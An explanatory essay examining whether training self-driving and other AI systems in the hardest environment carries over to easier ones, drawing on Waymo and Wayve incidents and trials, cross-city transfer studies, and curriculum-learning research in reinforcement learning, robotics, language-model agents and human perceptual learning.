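### Failures in the dense city itself

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it's safe to go, and they wait for the answer.

Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that the first lights failed around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars were sending far more requests for confirmation than usual, so replies took longer and some cars sat at junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at 5:55 p.m.

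A remote help system can work for hours and then fail quickly once requests arrive faster than workers can answer them. Suppose the workers can answer 10 requests a minute. If cars send 8 a minute, almost no car waits long, but if they send 12, the queue grows by 2 every minute and reaches 120 cars after an hour. The next car to ask will wait 12 minutes at a junction it could have crossed in seconds.

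Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo points out that not all of these were at dark traffic lights and that some were due to ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, fewer than 64, people had to retrieve the cars, and emergency crews moved two cars themselves.

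Waymo was already familiar with single dark traffic lights. Leftlane News' *Waymo van successfully navigates intersection with broken traffic light* (2019) covers a company video of a van dealing with one almost seven years earlier. But Waymo had rarely or never faced hundreds of them at once in San Francisco with a large fleet on the road. A test of one car at one dark light would have missed the problem, because each car's chance of getting stuck depended on how many others were requesting help. The coverage bound would have missed it too, because it assumes that this chance is the same every time the car meets the situation.

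Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need less confirmation. Both changes seem sensible, but only another large outage will test them properly.

Police hand signals are a better candidate for a common problem that is still unsolved. In the 2019 video, an officer was directing traffic at the broken light, and the van stopped and waited for the officer to wave it through. According to 界面新闻, the November 2026 recall concerns cars that stop for an officer's signal but may not stay stopped. Reuters adds that the recall followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed an officer before something temporarily obstructed the officer.

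If the obstruction blocked the car's view of the officer, the software may have treated the officer's command as finished. A crowded city should be an excellent place to learn that a command still applies when the person who gave it is hidden, since trucks and pedestrians constantly pass in front of people. One collision doesn't show whether the car often made this mistake or had rarely met the situation. A company can post a video of a success without knowing how often the same manoeuvre fails, and this fault led to a recall only after years of further driving, much of it in dense cities.

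People who say a car can drive in San Francisco usually mean that it drives well there on most days. So the argument that mastering the hardest city prepares a car for easier ones can fail because the car hasn't mastered the hardest city.

### How much these failures should count

Waymo can fairly say that these failures are rare. The filings up to June 2026 list 13 freeway events, 13 school bus events and one flood. By the end of that month, its cars had driven over 270 million miles on surface streets in the five cities with published crash rates, and those rates were well below those of human drivers. That is roughly one listed event per 10 million miles. This count omits later school bus violations and some freeway events that Waymo mentions without counting, but even ten times as many events would be only one per million miles.

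Violations per mile are a poor measure of how safely a car handles school buses, because the rate depends on how often the car meets one. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 20,000 miles and illegally passes 2% of them. That is only one violation per million miles, but a child crossing in front of a bus still faces a 2% chance that the car will pass illegally. The same car would commit more violations in a district with more school buses.

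Most of the failures also caused no reported injury. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault or from the 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn. But even if those 11 incidents were independent, having no collisions among them would be compatible with a collision risk of up to 24% per incident, at the usual 95% confidence level. Clustering weakens the evidence further. The DMV was concerned because construction workers are present in those zones, and a single collision at freeway speed could kill one.

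The strongest point in Waymo's favour is probably that it can correct its whole fleet. The school bus fix took 12 days to reach every car, and the first freeway fix took 13. No one can correct millions of human drivers this way, and many of them also pass school buses illegally. If each fix works and stays in place, it prevents the same mistake in new cities.

However, the same process can spread a new mistake. The August 2025 release carried the school bus fault to more than 3,000 cars. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" for incident data after major updates. That seems too strict if an update leaves most of the software unchanged, but in the school bus case, a change to one part of the system made an older feature misbehave in a situation the change wasn't meant to affect.

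The freeway and school bus problems also continued after the fixes. This weakens the more optimistic version of Waymo's argument, that each failure happens once and then disappears everywhere.

### Snow

Snow is the clearest example of a difference in kind between places where robotaxis might work. It interferes with driving in several ways that have little to do with how busy the streets are. Ice can cover a camera, for example, and a software update can't prevent that.

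Snow can cover the sensors. Falling flakes also reflect the laser pulses that lidar uses to measure distance, which can create false points in the air. Radar works better in snow but gives a coarser picture. Keeping the sensors clear depends on hardware rather than driving experience, and Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes a cleaning system with heating elements that does this.

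Snow also hides lane markings. A car can use a detailed map to locate the painted lane, but that may no longer be the right place to drive. Snowbanks can narrow the road or hide the kerb, and other drivers tend to follow the tracks of the cars ahead, which may run across two lanes, so a car that keeps to the painted lane could get in their way.

A gap that a car learned to accept in San Francisco traffic could be far too small on snow or ice, even if the car detects every other vehicle perfectly, because it needs more distance to stop. Ignoring reaction time, stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the car's speed, μ is the friction between tyres and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 30 miles per hour, a car needs about 43 feet to stop on dry asphalt (with a typical μ of 0.7), 150 feet on packed snow (0.2) and 300 feet on ice (0.1).

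Some of what a car learns in a dense city, such as how to recognise pedestrians, should still be useful in snow. Waymo says it is building its winter abilities on top of its existing models, and claims that the same system "navigating foggy San Francisco can navigate snowy Denver". But its preparations suggest that it treats snow as a separate problem. It has trained its software to distinguish snow, slush and ice from ordinary road, and to change the car's speed and braking when it detects less grip. It has driven in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It also makes cars lose traction on ice on closed courses, and can practise snow driving all year in simulation, including in a freak New Orleans snowfall.

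By October 2025, Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, compared with more than 100 million driverless miles overall. Even with no injury crashes in 90,000 miles of snow, its true rate could be as high as about 33 per million miles. Human drivers have roughly 2 to 7 per million miles, across all weather, in the five cities with published figures. Waymo's confidence about snow therefore has to rest mainly on simulation, closed-course tests and the assumption that much of its other experience still applies.

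Waymo's Denver service, which opened to the public in September 2026, will be an early test of that assumption. The test may not be very demanding, because Waymo limits when its cars run based on local weather. If the cars stay parked during the worst storms, a low winter crash rate will mostly reflect driving in milder conditions.

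## Does a driving model trained in one city work in another?

Waymo has no version of its software without driving experience in San Francisco, but researchers can make such versions of parts of a driving system by training the same program on recordings from different cities.

Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019), from Waymo and Google, tested this for the part of a driving system that finds objects around the car. Their paper, *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, released 1,150 recorded scenes of 20 seconds each, mostly from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View, a suburban city in Silicon Valley. They trained a lidar-based detector on data from San Francisco, from the two suburban areas, or from everywhere, and tested each version in both kinds of place. The score runs from 0 to 100 and rises when the detector finds more of the objects, raises fewer false alarms and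 judges more accurately which way each object is facing.

| Tested on | Trained in San Francisco | Trained in suburbs | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in suburbs | 36.7 | 44.0 | 45.3 |
| Vehicles in San Francisco | 49.2 | 42.5 | 50.3 |
| Pedestrians in suburbs | 19.9 | 20.6 | 25.7 |
| Pedestrians in San Francisco | 47.6 | 29.7 | 46.0 |

These scores come from the paper's results table. Its text gives slightly different gaps, such as 8.0 points where the table implies 7.3, but the pattern is the same.

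### Vehicles and pedestrians

Vehicle detectors trained in the other location scored lower than those trained locally, by 7.3 points in the suburbs and 6.7 in San Francisco. The San Francisco detector did worse in the suburbs even though it was trained on more labelled vehicles (2.9 million against 1.9 million) from a similar number of scenes. This suggests that the suburbs are different from the city rather than just easier, perhaps in the vehicles themselves or in how far away and how hidden they tend to be. Still, the San Francisco detector reached 83% of the local one's score in the suburbs, so most of what it had learned was useful there.

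The pedestrian results seem to give more support to training in the harder city first. In the suburbs, the detector trained in San Francisco did almost as well as the one trained in the suburbs, while the suburban detector lost 17.9 points in San Francisco. But the San Francisco training scenes had about 2 million labelled pedestrians and the suburban scenes had 210,000, counting the same person again in every scan. The San Francisco detector may have done well because its examples were harder, or because it had nearly ten times as many. A fairer test would train both detectors on the same number of labelled pedestrians.

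Local examples still mattered. Adding the suburban scenes to San Francisco's increased the number of labelled pedestrians by only about a tenth but raised the suburban score from 19.9 to 25.7. By comparison, going from half the full dataset to all of it raised the overall pedestrian score by only 2.6 points. The suburban scenes may have helped partly by showing the detector things that are not pedestrians, such as mailboxes and shrubs.

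Sun and colleagues give one score for each combination, so it's unclear how much the scores would change if they retrained the detectors. The gap between 19.9 and 20.6 could easily be chance, as could the apparent harm to pedestrian detection in San Francisco from adding suburban data.

### Why the harder city has the higher scores

Detectors trained and tested in the same place scored higher in San Francisco than in the suburbs, by 5 points for vehicles and 27 for pedestrians. The two test sets contain different objects in different numbers, so the higher scores don't show that San Francisco is easier.

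San Francisco's test scenes have about 25 labelled pedestrians per scan, and the suburban ones about 4.5. Suppose a detector finds 80% of pedestrians in both places and raises one false alarm per scan. It would make 20 correct detections per scan in San Francisco and 3.6 in the suburbs, so 95% of its detections would be right in San Francisco but only 78% in the suburbs. Its score would be lower in the suburbs because there are fewer people to find, even though it finds the same share of them.

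Comparisons along a row of the table avoid this problem because each row uses the same test for every detector. Using the San Francisco pedestrian score of 47.6 to predict the suburban one would have given an error of nearly 28 points, partly because of the way the score works.

### Other countries, sensors and weather

Researchers later found much bigger losses between countries. Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested nine detectors in *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors*. Detectors trained on Waymo's American recordings scored between 5 and 21 out of 100 at detecting cars in recordings from Germany.

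Much of the loss came from a mismatch in car size. Many detectors start from an anchor, a template box about the size of a typical car in the training data, and cars in the German recordings are smaller. Changing only the size of the template, with no retraining, raised one detector's score from 16.4 to 66.8, which shows that the detector had already learned most of what it needed. It doesn't show that the detector could have adapted on its own, because Eskandar and colleagues chose the new size by trying different ones on labelled German data. More training on difficult American traffic probably wouldn't have corrected the template size.

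The same adjustment barely helped on nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore with a coarser lidar, where the score rose from 18.7 to 21.3. Another remedy, resizing cars at random during training, raised the score on the German data from 16.4 to 41.9, but lowered it on Waymo's own data from 57.4 to 49.0 and on nuScenes from 18.7 to 14.1.

Lidar resolution comes closer to a single scale of difficulty than the choice of city does. Detectors trained on detailed scans did much worse on coarse ones, while detectors trained on coarse scans improved on detailed ones. This is a clear example of hard-to-easy transfer, probably because a detailed scan shows the same scene with more information, whereas moving from San Francisco to a suburb changes the scene itself.

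The result for weather was the opposite. Detectors trained on a larger set of clear-weather data did better in bad weather than detectors trained on bad-weather data. The amount of data is a likely explanation, since the clear-weather dataset had 4.7 million labelled cars and the rainy one had 312,000. A company choosing where to collect data faces the same trade-off between difficulty and quantity if hard conditions are rare.

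### Predicting what other drivers will do

After detecting other vehicles, a self-driving car has to predict where they will go. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) trained a prediction model on 10,000 examples from each of three cities. Using equal numbers removes the difference in quantity that complicates the pedestrian result. The model makes six guesses about where a vehicle will be in six seconds. The error is the distance in metres from the best guess to the vehicle's true position, plus a penalty of up to 1 if the model gave that guess a low probability.

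| Trained in | Error in Pittsburgh | Error in Boston | Error in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

In every city, the locally trained model did best. The model trained in Pittsburgh did 0.5 worse in Boston than the local model, while the model trained in Boston did 1.7 worse in Pittsburgh. Pittsburgh was also the hardest of the three cities for models trained elsewhere. These results fit a modest version of the training claim, that practice in a harder city prepares a model better for an easier one than the reverse. The model trained in Singapore, where people drive on the left, did poorly in both American cities.

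Feng and colleagues also compared whole datasets, using 30,000 examples from each. Models trained on Waymo's data did best on the other two datasets. Waymo's data was harder, judged simply by how far a vehicle ends up from where its earlier motion would have taken it. About 24% of its examples were in the easiest category, compared with 42% and 46% in the other two. It also had about twice as many turns, so it's hard to separate the benefit of difficulty from the benefit of variety.

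Training on harder data still worked less well than training on local data. With the full datasets, the strongest of the three models tested had an error of 3.10 on nuScenes after training on 1.8 million Waymo examples, compared with 2.86 after training on just 32,000 nuScenes examples. Training on all the datasets together reduced the error to 2.27.

### Planning a route through traffic

Tests of planning, the part of the system that decides how the car should move, have produced conflicting results on how much a change of city matters. They run in simulators that supply the planner with the exact position of everything, so they leave out detection errors.

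In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a planner to copy human drivers in Boston. In Singapore, it reached its goal in 42% of nine-second scenarios, against 55% for a planner trained on Singapore's drivers. The move lowered the success rate by 13 percentage points, and much of the remaining failure was due to a weak planner. The Boston planner left the road in 36% of the Singapore scenarios and collided in about 4%. A car trained in Singapore kept to the left in Boston and hit an oncoming car head-on.

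Wang and colleagues then trained the Boston planner by self-play, in which copies of a planner drive among one another and learn by trial and error. More training on Boston's roads helped somewhat in Singapore, but the gains levelled off early. Training on a map of Singapore raised the success rate to between 87% and 94%, without any recordings of Singapore's drivers. This is about the most direct test of the training claim for driving, and most of the benefit came from training on Singapore's roads.

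Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) found almost no penalty for changing cities in *TerraZero*. They trained five planners by self-play on different collections of maps and tested each on Waymo's data and in four cities. The planners' average safety scores across the test sets differed little, ranging from 0.722 to 0.740. Scores varied more by test city, with the five planners averaging 0.544 in Las Vegas and about 0.83 in the other cities. A planner trained only on American maps also drove as realistically in Singapore as one whose training included Singapore (0.747 against 0.748).

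Variety in training most plausibly explains the difference between the two studies. Wu and colleagues filled each map with randomly generated traffic, including jaywalkers, crashed cars and construction zones, and varied how the vehicles handled. Even the planner trained on five synthetic towns did nearly as well as the others. Detailed lane maps also show which side of the road to use, so the planner can learn to follow the lanes instead of always keeping right.

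The study also shows that a ranking of cities can be unreliable. Las Vegas had the lowest scores for safety, even for the planner trained only there, but Boston had the lowest for realism. Wu and colleagues attribute Boston's low score mainly to errors in the converted maps. Each planner was tested on only about 100 scenarios per test set, and in the safety tests the other vehicles repeated recorded movements whatever the planner did.

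*Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an earlier, rule-based planner that adjusts to how nearby vehicles behave. It also did nearly as well in a city missing from its training data, scoring 96.55 in Las Vegas without data from that city and 96.61 with it. However, both scores are close to the maximum of 100, which leaves little room for a difference between them.

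### From camera images to a planned path

An end-to-end driving model is a single system that learns to plan a path from sensor data, so unfamiliar buildings or lighting can affect its driving, just as unfamiliar roads can. In *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that such models do worse in new cities partly because standard training favours common situations over rare ones.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports results for a model trained only on data from Boston. Its planned paths were on average 0.61 metres from the human driver's path in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 metres away in three districts of Singapore. Its collision rate rose from 0.01% in Boston to between 0.10% and 0.51% in the Singapore districts. There was no Singapore-trained model for comparison, so harder roads there may explain some of the increase.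 The highest Singapore collision rate was about five times the lowest, so one city can contain quite different environments. Letting the model adapt while it ran reduced collisions in all three districts, but the lowest rate was still six times Boston's.

In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models in Boston after training them on either Singapore alone or both cities.

| Measured in Boston | Trained on Singapore | Trained on both |
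|---|---|---|
| Object detection score (higher is better) | 10.2 | 16.5 |
| Road and scene mapping score (higher is better) | 43.5 | 76.0 |
| Planned path's distance from the human's, in metres | 1.05 | 0.87 |
| Planned collisions | 0.44% | 0.37% |

The models trained on both cities also had more than twice as much data, so these gaps overstate the effect of the city. The artificial training images that Qian and colleagues generated are better evidence. Images in the style of Boston raised the detection score from 10.2 to 13.1, while images from the same generator in the style of Singapore raised it only to 11.2. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from showing the model what Boston looks like, which has nothing to do with how hard Boston is to drive in.

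Both studies compare planned paths with recordings, so a model's mistakes don't affect what happens next in the test. On the road, a small error can put the car in a position that its training didn't cover.

### Wayve's many-city trials

Wayve, a British company that develops end-to-end driving models, has tried the broadest test on real roads. Its *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes driving one model in 90 cities in 90 days, across Europe, North America and Asia, without retraining it or giving it detailed maps. By February 2026, the company had reported driving "zero-shot", or without training for the particular city, in more than 500 cities in a single year (Wayve, 2026).

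These trials are impressive, especially since few academic models have driven on a real road in even one unfamiliar city. But they don't measure how much performance changed between cities. People supervised the driving, and Wayve's account of the first 90 cities doesn't include how often they had to intervene. The trials totaled just over 10,000 hours, or about 110 hours per city. By the rule of three, even 110 hours without a failure would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 3 failures per 100 hours.

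Many of the cities weren't entirely new to the model either. Wayve says 62% were new to its test fleet, but it had no earlier data at all for only 14%. For another 47%, it had sparse data from carmakers or other fleets. The company trains on its partners' data and its own recordings from London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, so success in a new city can't be credited to London alone.

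Wayve makes that argument for London. In City AM's *Wayve*, a company representative says that London has 20 times as much changing construction as San Francisco and 10 times as many vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. She calls this learning on "the hardest use case first", much as Vogt once described San Francisco.

Wayve's expansion suggests that training in London didn't fully prepare its model for other countries. The company began working in the United States in late October 2024, according to Automotive World. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that the model needed 500 hours of American data, collected over eight weeks, to match its British performance. In Japan, the system drove on its first day, and a month of local data then doubled its performance on the company's internal measure, according to UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan*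 (2025). Wayve chose those measures and had reason to advertise fast progress, so the exact gains are uncertain. Although 500 hours is very little data for a new country, the model wouldn't have needed it if it could already drive as well in America as in London.

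## Why does training rarely begin with the hardest environment?

Vogt and Wayve both argued for starting with the hardest city, but researchers who train AI systems by trial and error usually start somewhere easier. If a system fails every attempt at a task, they all earn the same score, so the scores don't show which attempts came closer.

### Why a task has to produce both successes and failures

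Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system attempts a task and receives a reward if it succeeds, and the training program makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method for language models, the model attempts each task several times, and the program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed and a success earns 1, the average is 0.25. The program then makes the two successful attempts more likely and the six failures less likely. If all eight fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

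If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a group of eight is mixed is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

With eight attempts per task, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is 99% when the success rate p is 50%, 57% when p is 10%, and about 8% when p is 1% or, by symmetry, 99%. A model that almost always fails the hardest tasks therefore learns nothing from about 12 of every 13 groups, and neither does a model practising tasks it has nearly mastered. Making 64 attempts per task would raise the share of mixed groups to 47% at a 1% success rate, but it would take eight times the computing.

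Mixed groups also differ in how much the model learns from them. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the size of a training step depends on the spread of rewards in the group. Other things being equal, a group with one success in eight attempts gives a step about two-thirds as large as a group with four.

Experimental results are mostly consistent with the arithmetic. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested training on 190 maths problems, each of which a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The rewards produced no learning. In *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025), a model that practised only the hardest problems barely improved.

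Hard tasks can also be slow to learn even when they provide a training signal. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) follows 156 hard problems on which models improved slowly. These problems produced a mixed group 2.1 times per training run on average, compared with 5.3 times for easy problems. But 35 of them produced at least as many mixed groups as the average problem that the models learned.

Developers can get around the missing signal by giving partial credit, so that failed attempts earn different scores, or by supplying the right answer. A driving model trained to copy people has a right answer for every scene, even one it would have driven badly. Cruise's engineers could likewise study each mistake and work on a fix, which makes Vogt's argument for San Francisco more reasonable than the arithmetic suggests.

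### Does the order of examples matter?

A curriculum is a training schedule that orders or selects tasks by difficulty. Researchers used this approach before it had that name. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier work in which researchers evolved neural networks to drive a simulated car. By adding harder race tracks gradually, they produced networks that could drive tracks too hard to learn from scratch. The best-known paper on the subject is *Curriculum learning* (2009), by Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues.

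In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to find out whether the order of examples matters. They scored an image's difficulty by how reliably networks that hadn't trained on it classified it. Each network began with some of the images and received the rest on one of 180 schedules, with the easiest first, the hardest first, or in random order. None of the three orders significantly beat ordinary training, which uses all the images from the start. Many schedules beat the average ordinary run, but the advantage disappeared once Wu and colleagues gave ordinary training as many chances to get a good result.

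Showing easy images first helped when training was very short, at 1,760 or 352 steps instead of 17,600. It also helped when the researchers gave between 20% and 80% of the images wrong labels. At two of these noise levels, the best schedules left out the mislabelled images, which had scored as difficult. That is closer to cleaning the data than to building skills. Starting with the hardest images didn't help in either situation.

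Order may matter so little here because every image came with a label, so the network learned something from a hard image even when it guessed wrong. Even when the order was random, networks tended to learn the same images early, which gave them a rough curriculum. Most of the hardest-first schedules added the easy images later, so the study doesn't show what a network learns from hard images alone.

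*Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) also found that training order made little difference to peak performance, in this case for a language model fine-tuned to design neural networks. Random order matched or beat the curriculum's best score at three of five stages, but it was less stable, and at one point the model produced no working designs in 15 attempts.

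Curricula seem to matter more when a language model learns by trial and error. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), one copy of a model started a word task with three-letter words and moved to longer ones whenever its performance exceeded 70%. Another copy practised on words of every length from the start. The first copy learned faster and ended up better at every length, including the longest.

### Games with a difficulty setting

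Justesen and colleagues directly tested whether training on hard levels carries over to easier ones. They wrote programs that generate endless new levels for four simple video games, with a difficulty setting from 0 to 1. Some agents trained only at difficulty 1. For others, the difficulty started at 0, rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss, which tends to hold it where the agent wins about half the time. The researchers then tested the agents on new levels at difficulties of 0.5 and 1. The table shows their scores as a percentage of the highest possible.

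| Game | Trained at hardest setting, tested at 0.5 | Trained at hardest setting, tested at 1 | Trained with rising difficulty, tested at 0.5 | Trained with rising difficulty, tested at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelda | 69% | 64% | 87% | 66% |
| Solarfox | 67% | 63% | 52% | 41% |
| Boulderdash | 46% | 28% | 37% | 16% |
| Frogs | 1% | 0% | 81% | 57% |

In Frogs, the maximum score is 1, for reaching the goal. Agents that started at the hardest setting essentially never reached it, so they learned nothing that could carry over. The other games give points along the way, and there the agents trained at the hardest setting also did reasonably well on the medium levels. In Solarfox and Boulderdash they even beat the agents trained with rising difficulty, which had never got as far as the hardest levels. (The Solarfox result for training at the hardest setting comes from a single agent.)

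The Zelda results support the training claim less well. The table shows scores after 100 million steps. After 60 million, agents trained at the hardest setting scored 52% on the hardest levels but only 6% on the medium ones, which is worse than acting at random. The gap closed with more training, so it may have been a temporary instability. Still, agents trained only on medium levels already scored 78% on those levels after 60 million steps.

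Other experiments with adjustable environments have found that training that starts at the hardest setting can fail completely. In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), an agent trained only in the hardest environment never succeeded there. Agents with a curriculum succeeded every time, except for one whose curriculum had only the two hardest environments. *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026) rearranged the six segments of the game's first level. Agents won 95% of the time with the original order, 89% with random orders and 49% with the order reversed. The 49% is an average over ten runs, four of which almost never won.

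But a curriculum doesn't always help. In *CRAX* (2026), it improved results on two simulated movement tasks but not on a third. In *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a curriculum for controlling a power grid cut training time by 15% to 20%, but the agents performed no better.

### Robots on rough ground and a robot hand

Engineers who train walking robots in simulation often use a method that *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes to Rudin and colleagues. Many simulated robots practise at once, and each moves to harder or easier ground of the same type depending on how well it did. Someone must first rank the terrain by difficulty. The paper argues that such a ranking becomes nearly impossible to design by hand when speed, terrain and other conditions all vary together.

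*Guided Curriculum Learning for Walking Over Complex Terrain* (2020) shows how training can fail when it begins on the hardest terrain. Outside forces held simulated robots up and guided their legs, and the training program reduced these forces as the robots improved. When training began at maximum terrain difficulty, robots facing gaps, hurdles or steps never did well enough for the program to reduce the forces, and they couldn't balance once the researchers removed them. On stairs, however, a robot that started at maximum difficulty covered 44% of the test course.

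These comparisons are about learning to cross hard terrain, so they offer little evidence on whether robots trained only there could cope with easier ground. OpenAI's experiments with a robot hand are slightly more relevant. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), the hand's controller began training in a single simulated setting. The training program then repeatedly set one property, such as friction, to the edge of its current range. It widened the range if the controller did well there and narrowed it if the controller did badly.

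The researchers also trained controllers from scratch on four fixed ranges of conditions, and tested every controller on turning a block under the same conditions. The controller trained on a gradually widening range improved fastest. Among the others, progress was slower the wider the range. The researchers estimated that the test conditions varied less than three of the four fixed ranges, so the test was partly on easier conditions. But even the widest range included mild conditions, so no controller trained only on extreme ones.

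Gradual widening also worked better on the real hand. After the same training time, the controller trained this way averaged 13.3 successful turns in a row, while a controller trained on hand-picked ranges averaged 2.7. In simulation, the second controller had done slightly better (42.5 against 40.5).

### Choosing tasks at the edge of ability

Some programs choose each new environment to suit the agent's current ability. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses a measure called learnability, p × (1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. Ndzomga used the same product to find informative test tasks. The product is largest when p is one half, so a task that a system passes about half the time is useful both for measuring its ability and for improving it.

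*No Regrets* (2024) compared choosing training levels by learnability with choosing the levels an agent fails most often. In a simulated navigation task, the most-failed levels worked just as well for training once the researchers removed the impossible ones. Without that filter, the method performed poorly because it kept picking levels that no agent could solve. Engineers who look for the hardest roads could make the same mistake if they can't tell a hard situation from one that the car's sensors can't handle.

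*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes a program that generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard. Walkers trained from scratch on three of its hard courses never scored above 39.6, but success required 230. They learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stop, because falling over carried a 100-point penalty.

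The same program produced a clear case of hard-to-easy transfer. On flat ground, one walker had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. The program copied it to a course with small stumps, where it eventually learned to stand up and jump. Back on flat ground, the upright walker reached a score of 349 with further training, while the crouching one reached 309 after the same amount. Standing was better on flat ground too, but crouching had worked well enough there that the walker kept doing it. This is one example that the researchers selected, and the walker had begun on flat ground, so it supports practising on harder courses but not starting with them.

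### Language-model agents trained only on hard tasks

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran one of the most direct recent tests of the training claim. They trained two sizes of language model in five text-based environments: a web shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. In each environment, they sorted tasks into easy and hard by how often the larger model solved them before training, then trained separate copies on each group, with eight attempts per task. The table gives scores out of 100 on easy test tasks, with the smaller model's score before the slash and the larger model's after it.

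| Environment | Before training | After easy tasks only | After hard tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web shop | 21.7 / 44.1 | 90.3 / 88.1 | 86.1 / 87.9 |
| Search engine | 63.7 / 79.6 | 82.7 / 85.8 | 72.5 / 93.3 |
| Crafting game | 23.7 / 46.9 | 97.6 / 98.2 | 95.0 / 99.3 |
| Household | 26.8 / 40.2 | 93.2 / 95.2 | 96.1 / 97.5 |
| Grid world | 71.5 / 80.1 | 93.4 / 95.2 | 92.3 / 92.8 |

Practice on hard tasks improved performance on easy ones in all ten cases, usually by nearly as much as practice on easy tasks did, and in four cases by more. This is good evidence for the training claim within a single environment. But the models already scored between 2 and 48 on hard test tasks before training, so many groups of eight would have been mixed. Two of the environments also gave partial credit. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* found that fine-tuning on hard question sets was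 less reliable.

Much less carried over between environments, with training in one raising scores in the others by only about 3 points on average. After training in the grid world, the larger model's score in the web shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3. The two environments differ in kind, because the grid world lists the available actions at every step and the web shop doesn't. Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list.

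The order of training had a small effect. Agents that practised easy tasks before hard ones beat those with the reverse order in nine of ten cases, by about 2 points on average. Their advantage over agents that practised a mixture was only 0.6 points.

### Hard practice in people

Psychologists study a similar question in perceptual learning, in which people practise telling sights or sounds apart. Merav Ahissar and Shaul Hochstein reported in 1997 that the harder the visual task people practised, the less their improvement carried over to new positions and orientations. *Perceptual Learning in the Absence of Task or Stimulus Specificity* describes the field similarly, with coarse practice tending to generalise and demanding practice staying tied to the trained task. That counts against training only at the hardest setting, although the new positions and orientations weren't necessarily easier.

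A later paper, *Within-quadrant position and orientation specificity after extensive orientation discrimination learning*, cites evidence that the amount of practice matters too, because long training at the limit of ability makes the skill more specific. It also cites experiments in which a skill largely carried over to a new position if people had already seen the stimulus there during an unrelated task.

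The closest parallel to hard-to-easy transfer comes from *Feature discrimination learning transfers to noisy displays in complex stimuli*. People who had practised telling very similar faces apart got better at distinguishing less similar faces in visual noise. People may also be less likely than reward-driven programs to stall on impossible tasks. *Use of auditory learning to manage listening problems in children* describes people who got better at telling sounds apart by practising on identical pairs.

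### Keeping the easy skills

A curriculum may teach an agent to handle the hardest environment, but the agent can lose earlier skills as it learns. Xi and colleagues found little sign of this. In eight of ten cases, agents trained on easy tasks and then hard ones scored higher on easy tests than agents trained only on easy tasks.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks*, found only small losses. They trained three language models on maths problems of increasing difficulty. By the end, average accuracy was between 0.5% and 2.4% lower, in relative terms, than it had been just after the models practised each level. One model at first solved an easy problem but later got it wrong by applying a method suited to problems common at the harder levels. When the researchers penalised changes to the settings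 that mattered most for easier problems, the losses turned into slight gains.

Smaller agents can forget much faster. *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained agents to get past obstacles in a grid until they succeeded 80% of the time, then moved them to an empty grid. Practice on the easier, empty grid cut their success rate with obstacles to 10% or less, and the agents forgot and relearned the skill with each repeat of the switch.

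*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result in simulated parking. Agents using two of three training methods lost the ability to park perpendicular to the kerb after they trained on diagonal spaces. The third method kept training agents on stored perpendicular attempts, which preserved the skill until new data replaced those attempts. Agents that had first tried to learn parallel parking also did worse at the other kinds, perhaps because the attempt left them with bad habits.

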